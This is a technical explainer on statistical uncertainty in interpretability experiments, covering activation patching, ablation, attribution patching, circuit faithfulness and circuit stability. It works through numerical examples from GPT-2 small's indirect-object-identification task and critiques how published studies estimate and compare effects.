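# Statistical uncertainty and significance testing in interpretability results

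## What patching, ablation and attribution experiments estimate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in a text and assign a score to every possible next word. Researchers rely heavily on interventions, in which they change or remove one part of the network, run it again, and measure how much the output changes. They report the size of that change as a fact about the network, but it also depends on the limited set of texts they used and the way they intervened. A different set of texts would have given a somewhat different result, and estimating the size of that difference is a statistical problem.

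Components are the parts of a model that researchers intervene on. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. A component can be a head, a single neuron, a whole layer, or an edge, which is the connection that carries one part's output to another. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given text.

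### One activation-patching run

Much of the evidence comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

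The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". On a near-identical sentence in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the TransformerLens software library, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. The corresponding probabilities are 70% and 4.5%. Over 100,000 generated prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

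Activation patching asks how much one component contributes to that difference. It takes two prompts and three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a counterfactual input, here the same sentence with Mary as the giver ("Mary gave a drink to"), and save the activations. Many papers call this input the corrupted prompt or the donor.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
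3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved in step 1. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered total.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from the one in step 3.

Patching an attention head lowers the logit difference if the head carries information about which name occurs twice. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that in practice, experimenters always run many patches, sweeping over layers, word positions and prompt pairs.

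Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction noising and recommend trusting the logit difference when measures disagree. A head that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference, and the contributions of different heads to it roughly add. Probabilities are a worse measure because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

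The same experiment can run backwards. In denoising, the model runs on the counterfactual input and one component receives its activation from the original sentence. The TransformerLens notebook does this with eight prompts, on which the mean logit difference is 3.55 for the originals and −3.55 for the counterfactuals. The author then rescales each patched result:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual)

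A patch that brought the logit difference from −3.55 up to zero would score 0.5.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. If a behaviour needs both of two heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either head is sufficient on its own, noising one has no effect, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Experiments that test one component at a time generally have difficulty with effects that depend on combinations of components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses this problem in detail.

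GPT-2 small contains redundancy of this kind. One head in its tenth layer (numbered L9H9, because counting starts at zero) adds 2.99 to the logit difference directly, so removing it should leave about 0.57 of the original 3.55. But setting its output at the last word to zero lowered the logit difference only to 2.92, because other heads changed their outputs and made up most of the loss. The 2.99 is the head's direct contribution, and the drop of 0.63 is the net effect of removing it once the rest of the network has responded. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports "the importance" of this head has to choose between them.

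### Ablation, and what stands in for the missing part

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the network depend on the component's average output. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each activation with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. They computed this average separately for each sentence template, so it preserved information about the grammar but not the specific names.

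Resampling ablation is the noising run described above with a randomly drawn counterfactual input, whose activation replaces the original one. Unlike zero ablation, it uses a value that the component actually produces on some text, so the rest of the network is less likely to break for reasons unrelated to the task.

The choice of counterfactual also determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping the giver's name reverses the right answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead replaces it with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the logit difference can fall only roughly half as far. With either counterfactual, patching would miss a head that detects only that the sentence calls for some name, because its activation is the same on both prompts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching traces the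 difference between two prompts, and its results hold only for the distribution of prompts used.

### Attribution patching and circuits

Exact patching needs a fresh run for every component and every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each of them on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million patched runs, and the cost grows with the model. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). Write L for the output measure and z and z′ for an edge's activation on the original and counterfactual prompts. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

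change in L ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

The gradient ∂L/∂z is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate is constant from z to z′. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once.

The assumption often fails. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that approximate scores matched exact ones only weakly (R² = 0.27) and overstated effects by about a factor of two. The formula also gives an edge that matters a score near zero if the curve is flat at the starting point. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two such failure modes that produce significant false negatives. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the path between the two inputs (they used five). Its scores correlated with exact patching scores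 at above 0.8 on all six of their tasks, although its total error was not consistently smaller than that of plain EAP. If the formula misjudges an edge in the same direction on most prompts, adding more prompts will make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

Researchers use the scores to build a circuit, a small set of components that they claim carries out the behaviour. They average each edge's score over the prompt pairs, rank the edges by the absolute value of that average, and keep the top few hundred. They use the absolute value so that edges that work against the right answer can also be kept. Some researchers use a threshold or a greedy search instead of a fixed number. After selecting edges, researchers discard those that no longer connect to anything.

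Researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. They measure this by running the model on the original prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated. Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on original and counterfactual inputs. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, achieving 87% of its performance.

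Whether a circuit counts as faithful can depend on how faithfulness is defined. Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's average score with the model's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) averages a per-prompt measure of disagreement, such as the absolute difference between the two scores. A circuit that scores above the model on half the prompts and below it by the same amount on the rest looks perfect by the first measure but poor by the second.

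### The quantity behind the score

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put these experiments into a common notation. Let e be a component, x an input and x_corr its counterfactual. M_e(x) is the activation of e on x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure when the model runs on x with the activation of e set to m. The per-input score is

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

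The first term is measured on the patched run and the second on the ordinary run. S is negative for a head that helps with the task. Many papers measure restoration instead of removal, which makes a helpful head's score positive. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check which convention each one uses.

Hardly anyone cares about S for a single sentence. The claim is usually about a kind of sentence, and the matching quantity is the population mean

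μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)]

where the average runs over all pairs (x, x_corr) from a distribution D that the researcher has in mind. This μ_e is the estimand, the quantity that the study aims at. The average of S over the few hundred pairs that the researcher actually ran is the estimate.

The uncertainty in these experiments comes from sampling the prompts and counterfactuals. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network itself adds no randomness, because the input and the intervention fully determine every activation and the output. Repeating a run with both fixed returns the same number, apart from hardware rounding.

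An effect therefore has no definite size until the researcher states D and the exact score. Asiaee computes the recovery ratio for each prompt, clips it to between 0 and 1, and averages the results. The TransformerLens notebook averages the logit differences first, then computes a single ratio. The two procedures can give different results for the same runs, and clipping makes a head that harms performance look like one that does nothing.

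### Where the variation comes from

Méloux and colleagues distinguish variation due to the data from variation due to the method. A finer division that also includes training seeds is more useful for judging what a result supports. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights.

| Source | What could have been otherwise | Conclusion that it limits |
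|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which sentences the researcher drew | That the effect holds for this kind of sentence, beyond the sample |
| Counterfactual inputs | Which input supplied the substitute activation | That the effect belongs to the component, and not to one contrast between prompts |
| Method settings | Type of ablation, output measure, exact or approximate scoring, cut-off for the circuit | That another reasonable analysis would find the same components |
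| Training seeds | The random choices in training the model, or in training a tool used to read it | That the finding describes models trained this way, or features of the model and not of the tool |

Larger samples help with the first row, and with the second if the researcher draws counterfactuals at random from a stated distribution, but they don't help with the other two. GPT-2 small is the product of one training run, so a study of that model alone covers only one possible outcome of such training, however many prompts it uses.

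Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that patching results can depend heavily on how the counterfactuals are made. They patched heads on 500 IOI prompts and made the counterfactuals in two ways, by replacing the repeated name with the other one and by adding random noise to its embedding. The two methods flagged different sets of heads on every output measure they used. On a factual-recall task in a larger model, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The two methods estimate different effects, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also pushes the network into states that ordinary text does not produce.

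### The statistical vocabulary

The eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook illustrate the basic terms. Their logit differences are 3.34, 3.20, 2.71, 3.80, 1.72, 5.28, 2.60 and 5.77, with a mean of 3.55.

The standard deviation describes how far individual prompts lie from the mean, and here it is 1.37. The standard error describes how far the mean itself would typically move if someone drew a new set of prompts. For independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which here is 1.37/√8, or 0.48. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error but does not shrink the standard deviation, which reflects real differences in how the model handles different sentences. Readers cannot interpret a "±" unless the paper says which of the two it means. Zhang and Nanda use a third measure, the standard deviation between heads,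 and count a head as detected when its effect lies two of these standard deviations from the mean effect. Their rule identifies unusual heads but does not measure how precisely 500 prompts estimate any one head's effect.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the estimand in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. For the eight prompts, it runs from 2.4 to 4.7. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but they form four pairs, each using one sentence with the names exchanged. Averaging within pairs first gives a standard error of 0.22, less than half the standard error from treating the prompts as independent. A worse problem is that the notebook's author wrote the four sentences by hand, so it is unclear what population either figure describes.

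A null hypothesis is the specific claim that a test can reject, such as the claim that the model prefers neither name on average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here the p-value is below 0.001 if we again treat the prompts as independent.

Effect size is the magnitude of a result in interpretable units. For example, a logit difference of 3.55 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A tiny p-value does not imply a large effect, because with enough prompts even a trivially small effect will produce one.

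A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose that ablating a weak head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on average, and the drops vary between prompts with the same standard deviation of 1.37. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on eight independent prompts would detect this effect about 15% of the time, and a test on 64 prompts about 80% of the time. A non-significant result on eight prompts is therefore very weak evidence that the head has no effect.

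## How much scores vary from prompt to prompt

The eight logit differences in the TransformerLens notebook had a mean of 3.55 and a standard deviation of 1.37. Their coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was therefore 0.39. Researchers can use the CV to compare the spread of scores that differ in size or unit. For a patching score, it measures how far a component's effect on a single prompt typically lies from its average effect, relative to the size of that average.

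### Edge scores in GPT-2 small

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the score of every edge in GPT-2 small varies across inputs. They ran exact patching on one input at a time, then computed each edge's mean score, standard deviation and coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean). The exact scores had a CV of about 0.5, while scores from EAP, a gradient-based approximation of patching, often had a CV above 1.

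Their account of the tasks is inconsistent. In the main text, they say they ran the experiment only on IOI, which they scored by logit difference. But the accompanying plot is for Greater-Than, a task in which the model must predict a year later than one in the prompt. They scored that task by the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years. They include a plot for IOI in an appendix and list both tasks in the limitations section, so they evidently ran both. They don't report how many inputs they used in this experiment, so readers can't calculate a standard error from the published CVs.

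Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable" and not a fixed property. That seems too strong for an edge with a CV of 0.5, whose mean score is two standard deviations from zero. If its scores roughly follow a bell curve, the edge pushes the output in the same direction on about 98% of prompts. With a CV of 1, it does so on about 84%.

### What a wide spread does to an average

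Méloux and colleagues also infer that high variance makes "the aggregate estimate unreliable". Whether it does depends on the number of prompts. For n independent prompts, the standard error of the mean, as a fraction of the mean, is

relative standard error = CV / √n

| CV of the per-prompt scores | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.6% | 100 |
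| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 400 |
| 3 | 30% | 9.5% | 3,600 |
| 10 | 100% | 32% | 40,000 |

An edge with a CV of 1 is therefore easy to measure with a dataset of ordinary size. The same spread would be a serious problem with only ten prompts, or when predicting the edge's effect on a single prompt. Prompts that share a template are not fully independent, so the real errors can be somewhat larger than those in the table.

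A CV of 10, as in the last row, often means only that the mean is close to zero. Suppose one edge has a mean effect of 0.5 on the logit difference with a standard deviation of 0.25, and another has a mean of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second edge's CV is 20, forty times that of the first. Yet after 100 prompts its standard error is only 0.002, against 0.025 for the first edge, and the two effects are easy to tell apart. Edges like the second are common. When Syed and colleagues plotted EAP scores for IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. A summary of CVs over all edges therefore mostly reflects edges with small effects.

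An edge with a mean score near zero can also have large effects on individual prompts. For example, an edge that raises the logit difference by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half has a mean of zero and an infinite CV. The standard deviation and the average absolute score can both distinguish this edge from one that does nothing, but the CV can't. Reporting either of them alongside the mean is therefore much more informative.

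Separately, Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits they obtained changed when they resampled the prompts. But a circuit's membership also depends on how close together the scores lie near the cut-off, so this doesn't show that the averages are poorly estimated.

### Differences between prompts that are real

Much of the spread may come from the model doing different things on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Their method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head that attends to a particular word, it finds a small set of earlier outputs whose removal would stop the head from attending there. The method needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual input, so differences between circuits can't come from the choice of counterfactual.

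They used 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The correct name comes first in one order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and second in the other ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly, measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, and grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within them. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a small open model built for research, formed more groups, which followed the wording. In GPT-2 small, the head L9H9, which writes the correct name into the output, received quite different inputs in the two groups. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair, and L9H9 used that mark. When the correct name came first, L9H9 relied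 on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

A split like this could produce the whole of a CV of 0.5. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by exactly 0.5 on every prompt with the first name order and by exactly 1.5 on every prompt with the second. With equal numbers of each, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. There is no noise here at all, because anyone who knew the name order could predict the score exactly. In general,

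total variance = average variance within each type + variance between the types' means

The average of −1 describes neither type of prompt. It also depends on the mixture, and would be −0.7 if 80% of the prompts had the first order. More prompts would make the average for a given mixture more precise but no more informative about the head, so it is better to report the two means separately. A researcher who wants the overall average can fix the share of each type in advance, so that only the variance within types contributes to the standard error.

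Franco and colleagues didn't compute patching scores, so we don't know how much of the spread in the edge scores comes from name order. Researchers who have saved per-prompt scores could find out by splitting those scores into two groups by name order.

The amount of variation also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 inputs on six tasks in five models, taking the top 10% of parts by EAP-IG score. They then measured what share of each circuit was parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% for circuits made of single neurons. A second scoring method gave 78.4% and 4.5%.

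Few neurons recurred across prompts, but removing those that did hurt accuracy much more than removing random neurons on most of the tasks. Some of the higher overlap between larger parts comes from parts that the model needs for almost anything. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. Li and Subramani's scores are also approximations, so scoring errors probably account for some of the disagreement between neuron circuits.

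### Prompts and donors in resampling ablation

Resampling ablation has a second source of spread, because the score on a given prompt depends on which donor supplies the substitute activation. Let S_ij be the score on prompt i with donor j, and write it as

S_ij = μ + a_i + d_ij

Here μ is the population mean, a_i is prompt i's average over all possible donors minus μ, and d_ij is the result with donor j minus prompt i's average. The variance of a_i is σ_prompt², and the average variance of d_ij is σ_donor².

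Suppose a researcher draws n prompts and, for each of them, m fresh donors. Averaging over the donors of one prompt leaves a_i untouched and divides the donor variance by m, so each prompt's average has variance σ_prompt² + σ_donor²/m. Averaging over n independent prompts divides all of this by n:

Var(mean) = σ_prompt²/n + σ_donor²/(nm)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for language-model tests in which a model answers each question several times. Questions replace prompts, and repeated answers replace donors. Miller recommends adding repeats only until their contribution to the variance is small compared with the variance between questions, since further repeats barely change the standard error.

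For a fixed number of patched runs, the relative standard error is smallest when every run uses a different prompt, because the first term in the formula shrinks only with more prompts and the second depends only on the total number of runs, nm. Suppose that both CVs are 0.5 and that there are 1,000 patched runs. With 1,000 prompts and one donor each, the relative standard error is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 2.2%. With 100 prompts and ten donors each, it is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/1,000), or 5.2%. Adding more donors for those 100 prompts could not bring it below 5%.

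Extra donors make sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c_prompt and each patched run costs c_donor, the best number of donors per prompt is

m = (σ_donor/σ_prompt) · √(c_prompt/c_donor)

If the two variances are equal and a handwritten prompt costs as much as 100 patched runs, ten donors per prompt are justified. If a program generates the prompts from templates, the best number is close to one. A small pilot with at least two donors per prompt is still worthwhile, because the two variances can't be separated with only one. The edge-score experiment can't separate them, because Méloux and colleagues took their prompts from datasets that pair each one with a single counterfactual. Their CV of 0.5 therefore combines both kinds of spread, and the equal split in the example above is only an assumption.

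Reusing the same donors for every prompt changes the formula. A donor that happens to produce unusually large effects does so on many prompts, so this part of the error shrinks with the number of donors but not with the number of prompts. Mean ablation has a similar weakness because every prompt receives the same average activation. If the dataset used to compute that average is small, the error in the average affects every score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the size of this dataset as another choice the experimenter makes. Mean ablation also estimates a slightly different quantity. Because the later layers are not linear, the effect of inserting an average activation generally differs from the average effect of inserting individual ones.

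Repeating an experiment without drawing new prompts or donors doesn't show how much its scores vary from prompt to prompt. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols of two kinds and measured how the proportions changed the model's preference between two answer words. In three of their four designs, the proportions fully determined the order of the symbols, so five runs with different random seeds used identical prompts and selected identical heads. Li and colleagues say that this agreement does not test stability on new prompts. In the fourth design, each run used a new random order of the symbols, and the measured effect varied around 3.184 with a standard deviation of 0.097.

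### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

So far the scores have been exact, and their averages approach the right answer as prompts accumulate. Attribution patching adds an error of a different kind. On any given pair of prompts, its estimate differs from the exact score by a fixed amount. If these differences average to zero over prompts, they behave like extra noise. Otherwise, their average is a bias that remains in the final result:

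mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

This suggests another explanation for the high CVs of EAP scores, which Méloux and colleagues attribute to additional estimation noise. In their IOI plot, EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than exact scores. The CV rises because the mean falls by a larger factor than the standard deviation. Suppose an edge's exact scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while its EAP scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The CV doubles from 0.5 to 1. Over 1,000 prompts, the EAP average has the smaller standard error, 0.009 against 0.016, but it is 0.7 below the exact mean.

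Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to the terms that the first-order Taylor expansion leaves out. For a single activation value, the largest of these is usually

error ≈ ½ (z′ − z)² · ∂²L/∂z²

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature, which the second derivative measures, arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so you can't tell how large the error will be by inspecting the component.

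They compared approximate with exact scores for the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7% to 69%. For GPT-2 on IOI it was 18%, and attribution patching underestimated the head L4H11, which detects repeated words, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Adding the curvature term in five small steps reduced the 18% error to 3%. Adding it in one step can increase the error when the patch is large, as it did on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47%.

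Attribution patching can even get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, the approximate and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, however, exact patching gave a negative effect for what the paper calls directional perturbations, while attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any perturbation type.

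These comparisons don't show how much of the error would cancel in an average over prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On one set of prompts, they measured the exact effects of some attention heads and computed the average error in each measured head's attribution score. They then added that error to the head's average score on new prompts. On a task of completing factual statements, this cut the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in another, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. So most of the error in those averages must have been bias that recurred across sets of prompts.

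The correction didn't work everywhere. It increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B and had no established benefit on subject-verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in the IOI case. They made their exact measurements on the heads with the largest estimated effects on each prompt, and a head's error on the prompts where it was selected may differ from its error on the others.

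Taking the exact measurements on randomly chosen prompts avoids this problem. Suppose exact and approximate scores both have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Exact patching on 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.05. Averaging the approximate scores over 10,000 other prompts and adding the average gap from the 100 gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.02. The gain depends on the gap varying less than the effect itself. This probably helps explain another of Zhang and colleagues' results. When they used their exact measurements directly to estimate the average effects, the error was 6 to 15 times as large as when they used the same measurements to correct the approximation.

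### Ratios with a small denominator

Recovery scores, where 1 means full recovery, and faithfulness scores both have the contrast between the original and counterfactual outputs in the denominator, so a small contrast magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.1 in the patched logit difference changes the recovery score by 0.014 if the contrast is 7.1, the average in the eight-prompt notebook, but by 0.5 if the contrast is 0.2.

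Li and colleagues prove a version of this for sets of attention heads. They approximate the effect of changing the heads by adding up each head's direct contribution to the output. The resulting error in their normalised score is at most the error in the raw effect divided by the size of the contrast. The contrast varied widely across their four designs: it was 0.24 when all the symbols of one kind came first, and 3.18 when the order was random. A raw error of 0.1 could therefore move the score by 0.42 in the first case and by 0.03 in the second.

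A few prompts with weak contrasts can dominate an average of per-prompt ratios. For example, suppose four prompts each have a contrast of 4, of which patching recovers 2, and a fifth has a contrast of 0.1, but patching moves its output by 0.5. The ratios are 0.5 for the first four prompts and 5 for the fifth, so they average 1.4, which looks like more than full recovery. Dividing the total movement of 8.5 by the total contrast of 16.1 gives 0.53, which describes the data much better. If contrasts can come arbitrarily close to zero while the effect of patching stays sizeable, the population mean of the ratios may not exist, and then the average won't settle no matter how many prompts are used.

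The ratio of averages is steadier, and it has a simple approximate standard error. Write A for the movement on a prompt, B for the contrast, B̄ for the average contrast, and R for the ratio of the averages. Then

standard error of R ≈ SD(A − R·B) / (|B̄| · √n)

The approximation is good when the average contrast is many standard errors from zero. The formula also shows that a weaker counterfactual can increase the standard error. For example, replacing the giver's name with a third name produces about half the contrast of swapping the two names, which doubles the standard error if A − R·B varies equally in both cases.

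Two common remedies for extreme ratios change what the average measures. Clipping each ratio to between 0 and 1 limits the effect of extreme prompts, but it biases the average when the true value is near 0 or 1, because it cuts off errors more on one side than on the other. Dropping prompts with weak contrasts restricts the conclusion to prompts on which the model clearly distinguishes the two inputs. The researcher may want this, but the paper should then give the cut-off and the number of prompts dropped. Reporting the unscaled change in logit difference next to the ratio avoids both problems.

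### Comparing scores on the same prompts

Many claims in interpretability are comparisons. One head matters more than another, or a circuit performs almost as well as the full model. Running both sides on the same prompts makes such comparisons more precise. If X and Y are the two scores on a prompt, the average difference over n prompts has variance

(Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)) / n

The covariance is positive when both scores tend to be high on the same prompts, and subtracting it removes the variation they share. If X and Y are measured on different prompts, there is no covariance to subtract. If both scores have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.5 halves this variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

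Activation patching scores vary less from prompt to prompt because each one compares two runs on the same prompt. Suppose the ordinary and patched logit differences each have a standard deviation of 1.37, and the correlation between them is 0.95. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 0.43. With separate prompts for the two runs, it would be 1.94, and the study would need 20 times as many prompts for the same precision.

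Analyzing per-prompt differences is especially useful for comparing components, because papers usually list one average per head and leave readers to compare them. Take two heads with mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 over the same 200 prompts. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.022, which is strong evidence that the first head has a larger average effect. Readers might miss this if they saw only the separate 95% intervals, which overlap, running from 0.93 to 1.07 and from 0.83 to 0.97. They can't calculate the standard error of the difference from those intervals, so the paper has to report the interval for the difference or release the per-prompt scores.

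Zhang and Wang used paired comparisons to rank their correction methods. On 280 IOI prompts in Pythia-410M, two methods both had errors near 18%, differing by only 0.44 percentage points. The difference was still significant in a paired test (p = 0.022).

Pairing can also show that a comparison is less certain than it looks. Two heads might perform the same task on different prompts, with one active when the correct name comes first and the other when it comes second. Their scores would be negatively correlated, so the variance of the difference would be larger than the sum of their variances. The paired formula would still give the right standard error, while the formula for independent samples would understate it.

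## How score noise changes the circuit that is selected

Selecting a circuit means comparing each edge's score with a cut-off to decide whether to include the edge. A small error in the score can change that decision if the score is close to the cut-off, but not if it is far away.

### Edges close to the cut-off

Suppose six edges have true mean effects of 0.50, 0.30, 0.104, 0.100, 0.096 and 0.02, and a researcher keeps the three with the highest estimates. Each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The two strongest edges are always selected, but the third could be any of the next three, because their true effects differ by less than the standard error. If the researcher repeats the selection on a new sample of prompts, the third edge is the same only about 40% of the time.

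Otherwise, the two circuits share two of the four edges that appear in either. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit. Here it is 0.5, even though a typical score has an error of only 0.01.

In a larger circuit, the overlap depends on how many edges crowd around the cut-off. Let K be the number of edges in the circuit, s the standard error of a score, and ρ the number of edges per unit of score near the cut-off. If the errors are independent and the edges evenly spread there, each of two samples selects about d edges that the other leaves out:

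d ≈ ρs/√π, and Jaccard index ≈ (K − d)/(K + d)

For example, if a circuit has 200 edges, the standard error is 0.001, and every interval of 0.001 near the cut-off contains 40 edges, then d is about 23 and the index is 0.80. Using four times as many prompts would halve d and raise the index to 0.89.

The search for a connected circuit can magnify such changes. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 highest-scoring edges and, if these contain no path from input to output, add more, up to 2,000. If losing one edge breaks the only path, the search has to add more edges, which makes the circuit larger.

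### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits that EAP-IG found on different versions of the same data. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, which requires choosing a verb that matches a singular or plural noun. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets with replacement from the original prompts, generating fresh datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

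| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
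| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | not run |
| Published average | 0.561 (0.440) | 0.790 (0.300) | 0.799 (0.150) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. They also say bootstrap circuits are less faithful to the model than the others.

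The published averages are hard to compare because they cover different tasks. On the five combinations common to all three columns, the mean index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The mean error on fresh datasets for these combinations is 0.16, so almost all of the apparent drop in error from 0.300 to 0.150 comes from leaving out subject-verb agreement. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is uninformative because its circuit for that task usually had only one edge.

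Resampling doesn't explain the high errors of the bootstrap circuits either. When Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the original IOI dataset without resampling, the errors were 0.65 for Llama, 0.69 for Llama Instruct and 0.11 for GPT-2 small, nearly identical to the bootstrap errors. They took the original IOI prompts from Hanna and colleagues' dataset and new ones from a separate generator, so the two IOI columns probably differ in prompt type as well as resampling.

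The comparison is fairer on the Greater-Than and agreement tasks, because their errors are similar in both columns. For the two Llama models, the mean index is still lower under the bootstrap, at about 0.5 compared with 0.7.

### Why bootstrap overlap can mislead

A bootstrap dataset repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original. This is not a problem for an average score, because bootstrap averages vary around the original average about as much as averages from fresh samples vary around the population mean.

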